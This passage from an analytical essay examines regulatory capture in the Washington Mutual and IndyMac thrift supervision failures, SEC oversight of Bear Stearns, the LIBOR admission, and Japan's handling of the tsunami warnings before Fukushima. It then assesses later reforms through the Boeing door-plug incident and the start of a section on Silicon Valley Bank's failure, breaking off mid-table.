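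WaMu did not pass at least one warning on to its supervisor, the OTS. In 2005 the bank's investigators found fraudulent information in 83% of the loans they reviewed from one California office and 58% of those from another. They told two senior executives, but the OTS learned of the findings only after a mortgage insurer refused in 2007 to cover loans from one of the officers involved. WaMu at first claimed that legal privilege protected its report. The examiner in charge said this ended his confidence that he could rely on the bank to police fraud, but by then it was 2008.

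### The deposit insurer's attempts to look for itself

WaMu's second supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), would have to repay insured depositors from its fund of about $45 billion if the bank failed. The FDIC kept a full-time examiner at WaMu and rated the bank separately, from A to E, on the risk it posed to the fund.

| Date | FDIC risk rating (A best, E worst) | OTS rating (1 best, 5 worst) |
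|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | B | 2 |
| July 2004 to March 2007 | B/C | 2 |
| June to December 2007 | C | 2 |
| March 2008 | D | 3 |
| June 2008 | E | 3 |
| September 2008 | E | 4 |

In 2006 the OTS began to restrict the FDIC's access to WaMu. For about four months the FDIC's examiner had no desk at WaMu's new headquarters and no access to the bank's electronic document library for regulators. The OTS then refused an FDIC request to join an examination, arguing that the FDIC had not shown a regulatory need because it had not disagreed with any findings. FDIC staff replied that they could not disagree with findings they had no chance to check. The OTS later let them join some examinations but would not let them read loan files.

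Under a 2002 agreement between the banking agencies, the FDIC could start a special examination without the main supervisor's consent only if a bank was short of capital or had a rating of 3 or worse. Because the OTS rated WaMu a 2, the FDIC needed the OTS's consent to look for evidence that the rating was wrong. The rating also kept the FDIC from charging WaMu higher insurance premiums, which might have discouraged the risky lending.

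The OTS resisted the FDIC over Washington Mutual, but the FDIC was also slow to act. It supported the OTS's rating of 2 for the bank throughout 2007, even as the FDIC's own assessment of the bank's risk worsened. Its inspector general attributed this to the bank's profits. The FDIC never used its power to bring its own enforcement action. In August 2008, when its chairman, Sheila Bair, proposed lowering the rating to 4, the OTS director, John Reich, called that "a big error". The OTS agreed to the change on 18 September and closed the bank a week later.

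### Backdated capital at IndyMac

The OTS let others believe that WaMu was sounder than the agency's own files suggested. At IndyMac, a California thrift that specialised in mortgages without proof of income, an OTS official helped the bank publish inaccurate figures.

A thrift's parent company paid in new capital after a quarter had ended, and the thrift reported it as if the money had arrived before the quarter closed. *OTS Official Accused of Backdating IndyMac Capital Infusion* (Calculated Risk, 2008) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that this allowed IndyMac to count as "well capitalized" at the end of March 2008, when it would otherwise have been only "adequately capitalized". The lower category would have stopped IndyMac from taking brokered deposits, large sums that middlemen place with banks, according to Marketplace's *IndyMac backdating helped downfall* (2008). The banking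 consultant Bert Ely told the programme that the backdating kept IndyMac open for at least another couple of months. IndyMac failed in July 2008 and cost the insurance fund $10.7 billion, though most of that loss would have occurred anyway.

Other thrifts besides IndyMac also backdated capital contributions. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) covered six thrifts, and the auditors found the backdating inappropriate at all of them. According to the summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Treasury OIG*, an OTS regional director authorised it at IndyMac, and the agency's senior deputy director ordered it at another thrift. The OTS let it stand in other cases and made one thrift reverse it. An OTS spokesman quoted in International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating* called the matter "a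 piece of paper in a file" and said the transactions would have been acceptable if the thrifts had recorded a note, a written promise by the parent to pay. But without the note, a thrift had no claim on the money on the date recorded for the contribution.

Dochow, whom the OTS removed from his duties because of IndyMac, had overruled the objection to WaMu's loans a year earlier. He appears to have been serving the firms he supervised. The case in which the deputy director gave the order complicates this explanation, because the initiative came from inside the OTS. An agency can want to keep a weak bank open to avoid an embarrassing failure, whether or not the bank asks for help.

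### Firms that chose their supervisor

An American bank could change its supervisor by changing its charter, the licence under which it operates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised national banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts. Both agencies depended on fees from the institutions they supervised, so each lost fees when an institution switched to another supervisor.

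In October 2006, the federal banking agencies issued joint guidance telling lenders to check that borrowers could afford the full payments on loans such as Option ARMs. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had argued for looser guidance, using data from Washington Mutual (WaMu). Afterwards, by WaMu's account of a meeting, the OTS treated the guidance as flexible because it mostly used "should" rather than "must". WaMu calculated that complying would cut its Option ARM lending by 33%, and in March 2007 its chief risk officer advised waiting until the regulator or public opinion forced a change. That same month, Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, left the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for the OTS.

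The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Countrywide was looking for a gentler supervisor. Neither the OCC nor the OTS ever took a public enforcement action against the company. Still, the possibility that firms would leave could influence a supervisor even if few did. WaMu never had to threaten to leave, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes fear of losing it only as a possible motive for the OTS.

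The big investment banks had even more freedom, because they could choose whether to have a supervisor for the whole group. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, no agency had the authority to supervise them at that level, according to Compliance Week. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a voluntary supervision programme. Joining it let the firms' European operations avoid supervision by the European Union, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*.

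The programme also let the firms use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Suppose a fixed rule required $6 of capital for every $100 of mortgage bonds. A model based on data from years of rising house prices might require only $2, and a firm that used it could then borrow far more to buy bonds. The SEC would be checking the firm's risk with a measure that the firm had designed and had an incentive to keep low.

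Bear Stearns, one of the firms in the programme, came close to bankruptcy in March 2008 and sold itself to JPMorgan Chase. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that the firm had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. SEC staff had known that it was heavily in debt and overloaded with mortgage securities. David Kotz, the inspector general, said they had been aware of "numerous, potential red flags" and had not acted to limit the risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults itself in Bear debacle*. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme that September, and American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* quotes his conclusion that "voluntary regulation does not work". He had repeatedly asked Congress for the authority to supervise investment banks, which is evidence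 that the SEC's powers were weak but does not explain why its staff did so little with the information they had.

### An admission about LIBOR

Lenders around the world used LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, to price loans and other contracts. It was an average of the rates large banks in London said they would have to pay to borrow from one another. Nobody checked these figures against actual loans, so the benchmark depended on the banks' honesty. During the crisis, a bank that reported a high rate publicly signaled that other banks did not trust it.

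In December 2007 a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that LIBOR rates were too low. On 11 April 2008 another Barclays employee told Fabiola Ravazzolo, a New York Fed analyst, that Barclays was not posting "an honest" LIBOR. He said the bank was doing this to avoid unwanted attention and, according to CNNMoney (2012), thought other banks were doing the same. Ravazzolo was sympathetic and replied, "You have to accept it," according to Common Dreams' *Fed Knew of Rate Rigging Scandal, Did Nothing* (2012). The transcripts came from Barclays, and the New York Fed (2012) said that it could not vouch for their accuracy.

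The title of the Common Dreams article overstates its case. In June 2008 Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, sent the governor of the Bank of England recommendations for "enhancing the credibility of LIBOR", ForexLive reports. A British trade association ran the benchmark and Barclays was a British bank, so writing to London was a reasonable first step. The New York Fed had less power over LIBOR than the OTS had over WaMu, but it had a direct admission of false reporting, and the practice continued into 2009.

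The call is also relevant to Reiss's argument that industry tells more to a friendly regulator. The Barclays employee spoke freely to an analyst who was gathering market information and had no obvious intention of punishing him. The friendly relationship brought out the information, but officials then treated what he described as a flaw in the benchmark instead of misconduct by the bank.

### Was it capture?

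The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) describes the Senate findings as a case of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires an account of the public interest, and the OTS handbook can serve as one because it told examiners to act on risk before it turned into losses. There is strong evidence that the agency moved away from that standard to WaMu's benefit. In a May 2007 email, Reich called WaMu "my largest constituent". In July 2008 he emailed its chief executive that the OTS would require a nonpublic agreement to correct the bank's problems. He apologised for giving the news by email, wrote that he would have preferred a milder measure, and admitted that outsiders would probably be surprised that WaMu did not already have such an agreement.

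A belief in market discipline could partly explain why supervisors did not act. Ronald Cathcart, WaMu's chief risk officer from 2006, had worked under three regulators and thought that the OTS believed in self-regulation. If officials trusted a bank's self-interest to correct its mistakes, they would have been lenient without any pressure from the bank. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that the OCC had also been slow to act against failing banks after its examiners had identified problems.

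But the OTS was more lenient towards WaMu than towards its other thrifts. It kept its own records of problems at the others, and Reich wrote that it almost always imposed a formal agreement on a thrift with a rating of 3. A belief in markets or a lack of legal powers would have affected every thrift, so WaMu's special treatment needs an explanation particular to WaMu, such as its size, its fees or its closeness to senior officials. The fees are the most obvious candidate, but the evidence that they influenced anyone is thin. James Vanasek, Cathcart's predecessor, speculated about their influence at the Senate hearing, and the subcommittee said only that it was possible.

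The evidence that WaMu deliberately brought about this leniency is incomplete. WaMu asked for particular favours and got several. In August 2008, for example, the OTS agreed to drop an outside review of how the bank's directors were doing their job. It is much less clear whether WaMu created the deference or merely took advantage of it. Its relations with the examiners were often hostile, and one examiner called its regulatory department "a joke". If there was capture, it was among the senior officials who decided what to do with the examiners' work.

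The best evidence of cultural capture comes from the New York Fed, which supervised several of the largest banking groups. In 2009 its new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had done so badly before the crisis. Beim's internal report described supervisors who deferred to the banks, were slow to act because they sought consensus, and hesitated to disagree with their superiors. One employee told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. These were recollections after a disaster, and fear of superiors can silence staff even in an agency that no industry has influenced. Still, the accounts came from insiders, in a review the New York Fed itself had commissioned.

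Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to establish the causes of the crisis. Its six Democratic and four Republican members (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2011) split along party lines. In the commission's January 2011 report, the Democratic majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that regulators had ample power in many areas but chose not to use it. The majority blamed three decades of deregulation and faith in self-policing, which the industry had promoted with $2.7 billion of reported federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008. On this account, much of the industry's influence worked through Congress and prevailing economic ideas, so it would have affected even agencies that no bank had approached directly.

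Three of the Republicans, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, replied that European countries with different rules had also had credit bubbles and bank failures, so they argued that American deregulation could not be the main cause. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy for creating the demand for risky mortgages. Both dissents are about why the crisis happened, and both could be right without excusing the OTS. Wallison's account fits WaMu poorly, since the bank justified its riskier loans in its own documents by their profit margins. The foreign failures weaken any claim that a tougher OTS would have prevented the crisis, but it could still have limited what WaMu lent. The OTS had the power to order the bank to stop unsafe practices, and its staff were still drafting a recommendation to use that power when the bank failed.

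## Why did Japan's nuclear regulator not force a response to the tsunami warnings before Fukushima?

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) received the most alarming tsunami estimate for the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 7 March 2011, four days before the wave came. But NISA had known since 2006 that a wave high enough to reach the plant's buildings could cut off all its electricity. It had also let the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), postpone the review that should have dealt with tsunamis.

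On 11 March an earthquake of magnitude 9 cut the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel gives off heat long after shutdown and needs constant cooling. About fifty minutes later the tsunami flooded the emergency generators, the seawater pumps and much of the battery supply. The fuel in three reactors melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) compares the five nuclear plants on that coast that the earthquake and tsunami affected, of which only Daiichi had a meltdown.

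Two official inquiries emphasized different causes. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission known as NAIIC, which interviewed 1,167 people. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), NAIIC called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The Cabinet had already set up the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, whose *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (July 2012) put more weight on the fact that safety measures were voluntary and the regulator did not have enough expertise.

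### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

The government created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in January 2001 within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Another part of METI promoted nuclear power, which Japan had treated as a national goal since the 1970s oil shocks. Officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry, so an inspector who made trouble for the nuclear programme might later work for the people who ran it. A separate body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), wrote the guidelines for reviewing reactors but could not give orders to power companies.

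Japanese ministries also had a custom, called amakudari or "descent from heaven", of placing retiring officials in the industries they had dealt with. METI counted 68 former officials who had joined power companies as executives or advisers over fifty years. Toru Ishida, who had headed METI's energy agency until 2010, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011 and left that April after public criticism. The custom gave officials a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, but it is weak evidence of capture. Sixty-eight people in fifty years is little more than one a year, and nobody has shown that a particular job rewarded a particular decision.

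The companies' control of technical knowledge probably mattered more. In 2002, a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers produced the standard method for estimating tsunami heights, using the power companies' joint research. NAIIC found that the companies had been improperly involved and that NISA adopted the method without checking its validity. When the NSC began revising its earthquake guidelines in 2001, it put no tsunami specialist on the revision subcommittee because it thought seismologists could cover the subject.

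### The falsified inspection records

After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura in 1999, Japan introduced a procedure for nuclear workers to report violations to the government. In July 2000 the ministry received a letter from Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi for the contractor General Electric. He wrote that in 1989 he had found cracks in a steam dryer, a component inside the reactor vessel, and that TEPCO had wanted the evidence kept out of the record.

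The officials left it to TEPCO to look into the allegation, which the company did not confirm. They also gave TEPCO material that identified Sugaoka. He no longer worked for General Electric, so he had less to lose than most informants. But any plant worker who later heard of the case would have learned that a letter to the regulator could end up with the employer.

NISA inherited the case when it opened in 2001, and made progress only once General Electric began to cooperate and search its own records. On 29 August 2002, more than two years after the letter, NISA announced that TEPCO might have falsified inspection records in 29 cases at three plants. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned. The company then admitted it had rigged airtightness tests of the containment vessel at Daiichi's Unit 1 in 1991 and 1992, and NISA ordered that reactor to stay shut for a year. By April 2003 TEPCO had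 stopped all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

An agency working entirely for TEPCO would probably not have let the matter go that far. The reporting procedure was new, so inexperience may explain part of the delay. But it does not explain why officials asked the accused company to determine whether the accusation was true when another company had records of the same inspections.

According to the Investigation Committee's chapter *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, an expert panel first met on 13 September 2002, 15 days after the announcement, and on 5 November the Cabinet approved a bill that strengthened the operators' duty to keep records. In October 2003 NISA also made the periodic safety review compulsory. Operators had previously carried out this ten-yearly assessment of each plant voluntarily. But NISA stopped receiving the operators' estimates of the probability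 of core damage and their plans for severe accidents through the review, and it stopped checking the reviews itself. A reform aimed at dishonest records therefore left NISA with less information about the kind of accident that happened in 2011.

### Wave heights from 3 metres to 15

Fukushima Daiichi's seawater pumps stood 4 metres above sea level, and the buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres. A wave between those heights could cut off the plant's seawater cooling, and a wave above 10 metres would also reach the emergency generators and batteries.

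| Date | Height at the plant | Basis | What NISA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | 3.1 m | Highest wave at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile | The permits predate NISA |
| 2002 | 5.7 m, later 6.1 m | The civil engineers' method, which used written records of past tsunamis | Received TEPCO's report in March 2002 and gave no instructions |
| 2008 | More than 9 m | A model of the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | Heard of it in August and September 2009 and asked for no measures |
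| 2008 | More than 15 m | The government's 2002 earthquake forecast | Received it on 7 March 2011 |
| 11 March 2011 | About 14 m | The level the floodwater reached | |

TEPCO raised its pumps to suit the new figure. But the civil engineers' method could not account for tsunamis missing from written records, and reliable records went back only 300 or 400 years. On 31 July 2002, a government body called the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a forecast that undermined the figure. It covered a strip of sea floor along the Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides under another. Earthquakes in parts of that strip had caused unusually large tsunamis, and the headquarters concluded that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along it, including off Fukushima, where none was on record. It put the chance of one somewhere in the strip at about 20% over thirty years.

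On 5 August, three weeks before it announced the falsified records, NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami that such an earthquake would cause off Fukushima. In an email that later emerged in a lawsuit, a TEPCO engineer wrote that he had resisted for about forty minutes. NISA dropped the request, and TEPCO did not do the calculation until six years later.

In September 2006 the NSC finished its new earthquake guidelines, which for the first time included a clause on tsunamis, and NISA ordered the companies to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO filed an interim report on Daiichi's Unit 5 in March 2008 and on the other five units in June 2009. NISA accepted the Unit 5 report in 2009, although the interim reports covered only the reactor buildings and seven of many other important installations. Both left tsunamis to the final report, and TEPCO has pointed out that it announced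 this publicly at the time. The final report was due in June 2009, but NAIIC found that TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016. NISA did not hold the company to the earlier date, and the official answer on tsunamis was delayed by more than six years.

Between April and May 2008, TEPCO's engineers applied the 2002 forecast to the plant and obtained a wave of more than 15 metres. TEPCO later described this as a trial calculation based on hypothetical assumptions, because nobody had yet developed a model of the earthquake source off Fukushima. The engineers had used one from the Sanriku coast, about 200 kilometres to the north. TEPCO started no protective work, and in June 2009 it asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question.

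It treated the lower estimate the same way, arguing that the research behind the Jogan model was not final. According to the Investigation Committee, NISA did not ask for any construction work when TEPCO showed it this estimate in 2009. The estimated water level was below the reactor buildings but well above the pumps, and NISA already knew that losing the pumps could damage the reactor cores.

In early March 2011 the earthquake headquarters was preparing a new edition of its forecast that would cover the Jogan earthquake. On 3 March TEPCO asked its officials to state that the earthquake's source was still unidentified, and to change a passage that read as if such earthquakes happened often. The officials agreed to consider making the text clearer. They rewrote it entirely after the disaster, and the version they published that November put the average interval between earthquakes of this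 type at about 600 years.

### Rules on blackouts and severe accidents

A regulator could ask what would happen to a plant that lost electricity without knowing the height of the next tsunami. In a station blackout, a plant loses all alternating-current power, both from the grid and from its own generators. Regulators in other countries had tightened their rules on blackouts, and on severe accidents generally, after Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

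In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that operators should plan for severe accidents using their own expertise and that no authority needed to regulate the details. The ministry's 1992 plan covered only internal causes, such as broken equipment or human error, not earthquakes or tsunamis. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC) found that some of the equipment the companies installed for severe accidents was weaker than the equipment for normal operation.

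NAIIC's strongest evidence of collusion concerns blackouts. Regulators told the operators that they need not consider a station blackout, because it was improbable and other safeguards existed, and then asked them to write the report justifying this. NAIIC had to use its legal power to get the documents after NISA did not answer several requests. Unlike the inspector in the lift example, who accepted the engineer's reassurance because she did not know about cold grease, the regulators had reached their conclusion before they asked the industry for reasons.

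The utilities lobbied through their association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. When regulators began to favour binding rules on severe accidents around 2010, the federation pressed them to slow down. According to NAIIC, the companies feared that new rules would help people suing to close reactors and would force costly changes to existing plants. The regulators also worried about admitting gaps in existing precautions. When the NSC reviewed its disaster guidelines in 2006, it feared that new precautions would alarm residents whom it had repeatedly told that nuclear power was safe. The mayor of Futaba, one of the towns beside the plant, recalled that TEPCO and NISA always told him there would never be an accident.

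NISA also failed to pass on a useful foreign precaution. In February 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the US nuclear regulator ordered American plants to prepare ways of keeping reactors cool even if explosions or fire destroyed large parts of the site. NAIIC thought the same measures might have prevented the accident at Fukushima. The US regulator kept the order's contents secret, so TEPCO could not have read them itself.

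### How firm was the forecast?

NISA's defenders can point out that others also doubted the 2002 forecast. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates disaster planning, asked the headquarters to add a preface warning about the limits of the data. That warning covered the figures for likelihood and size and did not single out the idea that a tsunami earthquake could strike off Fukushima. Between 2003 and 2006, a panel of the Central Disaster Management Council, which decides what Japan's disaster plans must cover, discussed the forecast. Many participants at one meeting wanted to include places with no recorded earthquake. The final report left them out because, the council's staff explained, a plan that creates legal duties needs persuasive grounds. Because the council did not regulate power companies, honest caution is a plausible reason for its decision.

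The Investigation Committee interviewed several seismologists and found that they were also divided. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a leading supporter of the forecast, argued that the historical record was too short to rule anything out. Others thought that these earthquakes could occur only in particular places. Hardly anyone expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the Japan Trench. The 2011 earthquake appears to have combined two kinds of earthquake that researchers had studied separately, so the forecast was right that a large tsunami could strike off Fukushima but wrong about the earthquake that would cause it.

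The Carnegie Endowment (2012) still judged the accident preventable, and argued that TEPCO and NISA could conceivably have predicted a massive tsunami if they had followed international best practice. On this view, the doubts about one forecast matter less, because the mistake was to rely on only four centuries of records.

TEPCO also defended its inaction by arguing that the risk was not high. It estimated the yearly chance of a tsunami above the plant's design height at about one in 10,000. That is about 0.4% over forty years. But Japan had 17 nuclear power sites, and if each had carried the same risk independently, the chance of such a wave at one or more of them in forty years would have been nearly 7%. NISA was responsible for all the sites, so it should have seen a larger risk than any one company did. NAIIC noted that TEPCO used a biased calculation to argue that a tsunami was unlikely,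 and that TEPCO then called probabilistic methods too uncertain to justify protective measures.

### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the forecast required anyone to act. Three former TEPCO executives, Tsunehisa Katsumata, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, stood trial for professional negligence after a citizens' panel overrode the prosecutors' decision not to charge them. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019 because it did not consider the forecast reliable enough to require them to shut down the plant. A higher court agreed in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025.

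In a separate lawsuit, shareholders sued former executives to make them compensate TEPCO for its losses. The Tokyo District Court found the forecast credible and in July 2022 ordered four of them to pay 13.3 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the danger clearly enough to have a duty to halt the reactors. The shareholders said they would appeal.

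Evacuees argued that the state was liable because it should have used its regulatory powers to make TEPCO act. In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected the claim by three votes to one, without deciding whether the government should have foreseen the tsunami. The majority reasoned that, if ordered to act, TEPCO would have built a sea wall designed for the tsunami it had estimated. That wall would probably not have kept out the real tsunami, which was larger and came from another direction.

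Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the government should have ordered protection and that waterproofing the buildings could have prevented the accident. He and the majority disagreed about what a competent regulator would have demanded. If NISA could only have approved whatever wall TEPCO proposed, the majority is probably right. An agency with its own engineers might have asked for watertight doors and a generator on higher ground, which would have helped even if a wave had topped the wall.

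The rulings don't settle whether the industry captured NISA, because a regulator can persistently favour an industry without causing a specific accident. The criminal court considered whether the defendants could have foreseen a particular danger, and the Supreme Court considered whether an order would have prevented the accident.

### Did the industry capture NISA?

NAIIC called the regulators' relationship with the industry "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'". It also attributed the capture to the regulators' lack of expertise, a looser use of the term than Carpenter and Moss would accept.

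Their first requirement is a standard of public interest, which the 2006 guidelines and NISA's order to apply them provide. Their second is a shift towards the industry's interest, and the evidence for this is strong. By March 2011 TEPCO had made none of the required earthquake reinforcements to Units 1 to 3, and the tsunami review had no effective deadline. NISA neither published its tsunami instructions to TEPCO nor kept records of them, so outsiders could not have pressed it to enforce them.

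The third requirement is intent and effect. The evidence of intent is better than in the American cases, because NAIIC traced lobbying by the companies' federation on the rules themselves. Effect is harder to show. The lobbying on severe accidents intensified in 2010, and new rules could hardly have changed the plant by the following March. The industry's earlier influence on the earthquake guidelines could have mattered more. The forty minutes of resistance in 2002 could have too, although NISA could have insisted.

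TEPCO kept the 15-metre estimate from NISA for almost three years, which is some evidence against capture, as Boeing's secrecy was. But NISA did nothing when it saw the 9-metre estimate in 2009, so TEPCO may have had less to fear than it thought.

The strongest rival explanation is that NISA was serving the government, which wanted nuclear power. NISA belonged to METI, the ministry that carried out that policy. This would explain why the regulators offered leniency on blackouts before the operators had justified it. It would also fit NAIIC's finding that TEPCO obeyed and relied on METI even as it worked to weaken the rules. The two explanations overlap, since the companies had good reason to keep the policy in place, but they call for different remedies. If the pressure came from the ministry, limiting contact between inspectors and companies would have done little.

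A lack of expertise explains why NISA accepted the civil engineers' method, and perhaps why it failed to answer the 2002 report, but not the missing records or the lapsed deadline. Weak legal powers may have played a part, because Japanese law did not clearly require old reactors to meet new standards, but NISA did not use its powers of persuasion.

In the English version of the report, NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced its fundamental causes to reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, and insularity. He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studies Japan, objected in the *Financial Times* that blaming culture lets the people responsible escape blame.

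The evidence mostly supports Curtis. Another Japanese company, Tohoku Electric, built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above the sea, and the plant shut down safely although it was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. Deference to companies and reluctance to contradict superiors also appeared at the FAA and the New York Fed. National character is not needed to explain the lobbying that NAIIC described, because TEPCO wanted to avoid lawsuits and shutdowns, as a power company anywhere might. Culture may help to explain why so few people inside NISA objected, but NAIIC's recommendations were about institutions, and the first was for a permanent Diet committee to supervise the regulator.

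## Did the reforms after each disaster make reporting work?

Legislators rewrote the rules after all three disasters, and a later event has tested each set of reforms. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024. In January 2026 Japan's new nuclear regulator announced that it had halted its review of the Hamaoka plant because the operator had submitted misleading earthquake data. None of these events repeated the original disaster, so they are imperfect tests, but they do show whether firms had become more open and whether regulators acted sooner on what they knew.

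### Aviation: new duties on design, and a fault on the factory floor

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed the failures over MCAS. A manufacturer must now give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate its findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It must also approve each person a company proposes for its ODA unit. Members of the unit can speak directly to FAA advisers, and company supervisors who interfere with them risk a fine.

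If these rules had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to report the redesign of MCAS, and the representative who worried about repeated activation could have taken his doubts outside the company. But Boeing would still have paid him. An expert panel ordered by Congress in the same act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had given managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, though they could still do so through decisions on salaries and layoffs.

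Baibolov (2025), in *The Boeing 737 MAX Crisis as a Case Study*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, compared congressional hearings from 2019 and 2021 and concluded that the FAA's reform was partial. Officials at first deflected blame and later questioned the assumptions behind delegation. However, congressional testimony is weak evidence of what FAA inspectors do.

Congress relaxed one of the act's requirements within two years. The act had barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, which threatened two versions of the MAX still awaiting approval. Boeing lobbied for relief, and that month Congress exempted both versions in return for other safety improvements.

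On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers had opened the plug at Boeing's factory so that a contractor could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal. A record would have prompted an inspection. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. It added that the FAA's audits had failed to make Boeing correct repeated lapses in documenting the removal of parts.

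In the lift example, this is the stage at which the technician has to notice the fault and write it down. The 2020 act did little about that stage on the factory floor because Congress was legislating about design. Delegation cannot explain the accident either. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, according to FAA (2026), so the agency itself had certified the Alaska aircraft. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate and are separate from design approval. The FAA's inspectors had no record that would have led them to look behind the panel.

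The FAA then capped production of the MAX (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026). It also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025). That is roughly what Boeing would have lost on three of Southwest's aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training for the MAX. The cap was a much heavier penalty, because Boeing cannot earn money on aircraft it isn't allowed to build.

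The FAA nearly loosened its control just before the accident. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post, summarizes what the Department of Transportation's inspector general found about an attempt in August 2023 to give Boeing back its authority over certificates. FAA officials had no objective criteria for the decision, and inspectors were finding more problems on the 737. For the 787, whose certificates the FAA had taken over in 2022, they relied on only three inspections.

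The FAA was more careful the next time. From 29 September 2025, it and Boeing issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch the production process. After eight months the agency reported comparable quality findings in its own weeks and Boeing's. Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has issued the certificates for all new aircraft of both types. The FAA also renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025.

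The trial gave the FAA a real comparison, which it had lacked in 2023, but such comparisons are poor at detecting rare dangers. If Boeing's inspectors passed one aircraft in a thousand with a dangerous defect that the FAA's inspectors would have caught, and Boeing signed for 200 aircraft during its weeks, the chance that even one of them had such a defect would be about 18%. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results. The better argument for the decision is that a check at the end of the line did not find the missing bolts, so inspectors may do more good earlier in the process. That will depend on whether the FAA uses the time it has saved for earlier inspections.

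### Finance: Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and moved most of its thrifts to the OCC. It also limited when banks under an enforcement order or a similar agreement with their supervisor could change charters. That limit might not have stopped Countrywide, which had faced no public enforcement action when it changed charters. The FDIC also negotiated wider access to banks that other agencies supervised, so that a favourable rating could no longer keep it out, as it had at WaMu.

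Dodd-Frank also set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to apply to companies between $100 billion and $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was growing towards that range. It served technology and life-science companies, and its parent tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value just as customers began to withdraw their cash.

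On 8 March 2023 the parent announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, and the state regulator closed the bank that day. By comparison, WaMu had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days.

In the *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 inquiry into Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve was unusually frank about how slowly its supervisors acted. The bank and its parent had 31 open supervisory findings when they failed, about three times as many as their peers.

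| Date | What supervisors concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | The bank managed interest-rate risk poorly | Gave written or spoken advice, with no formal finding until November 2022 |
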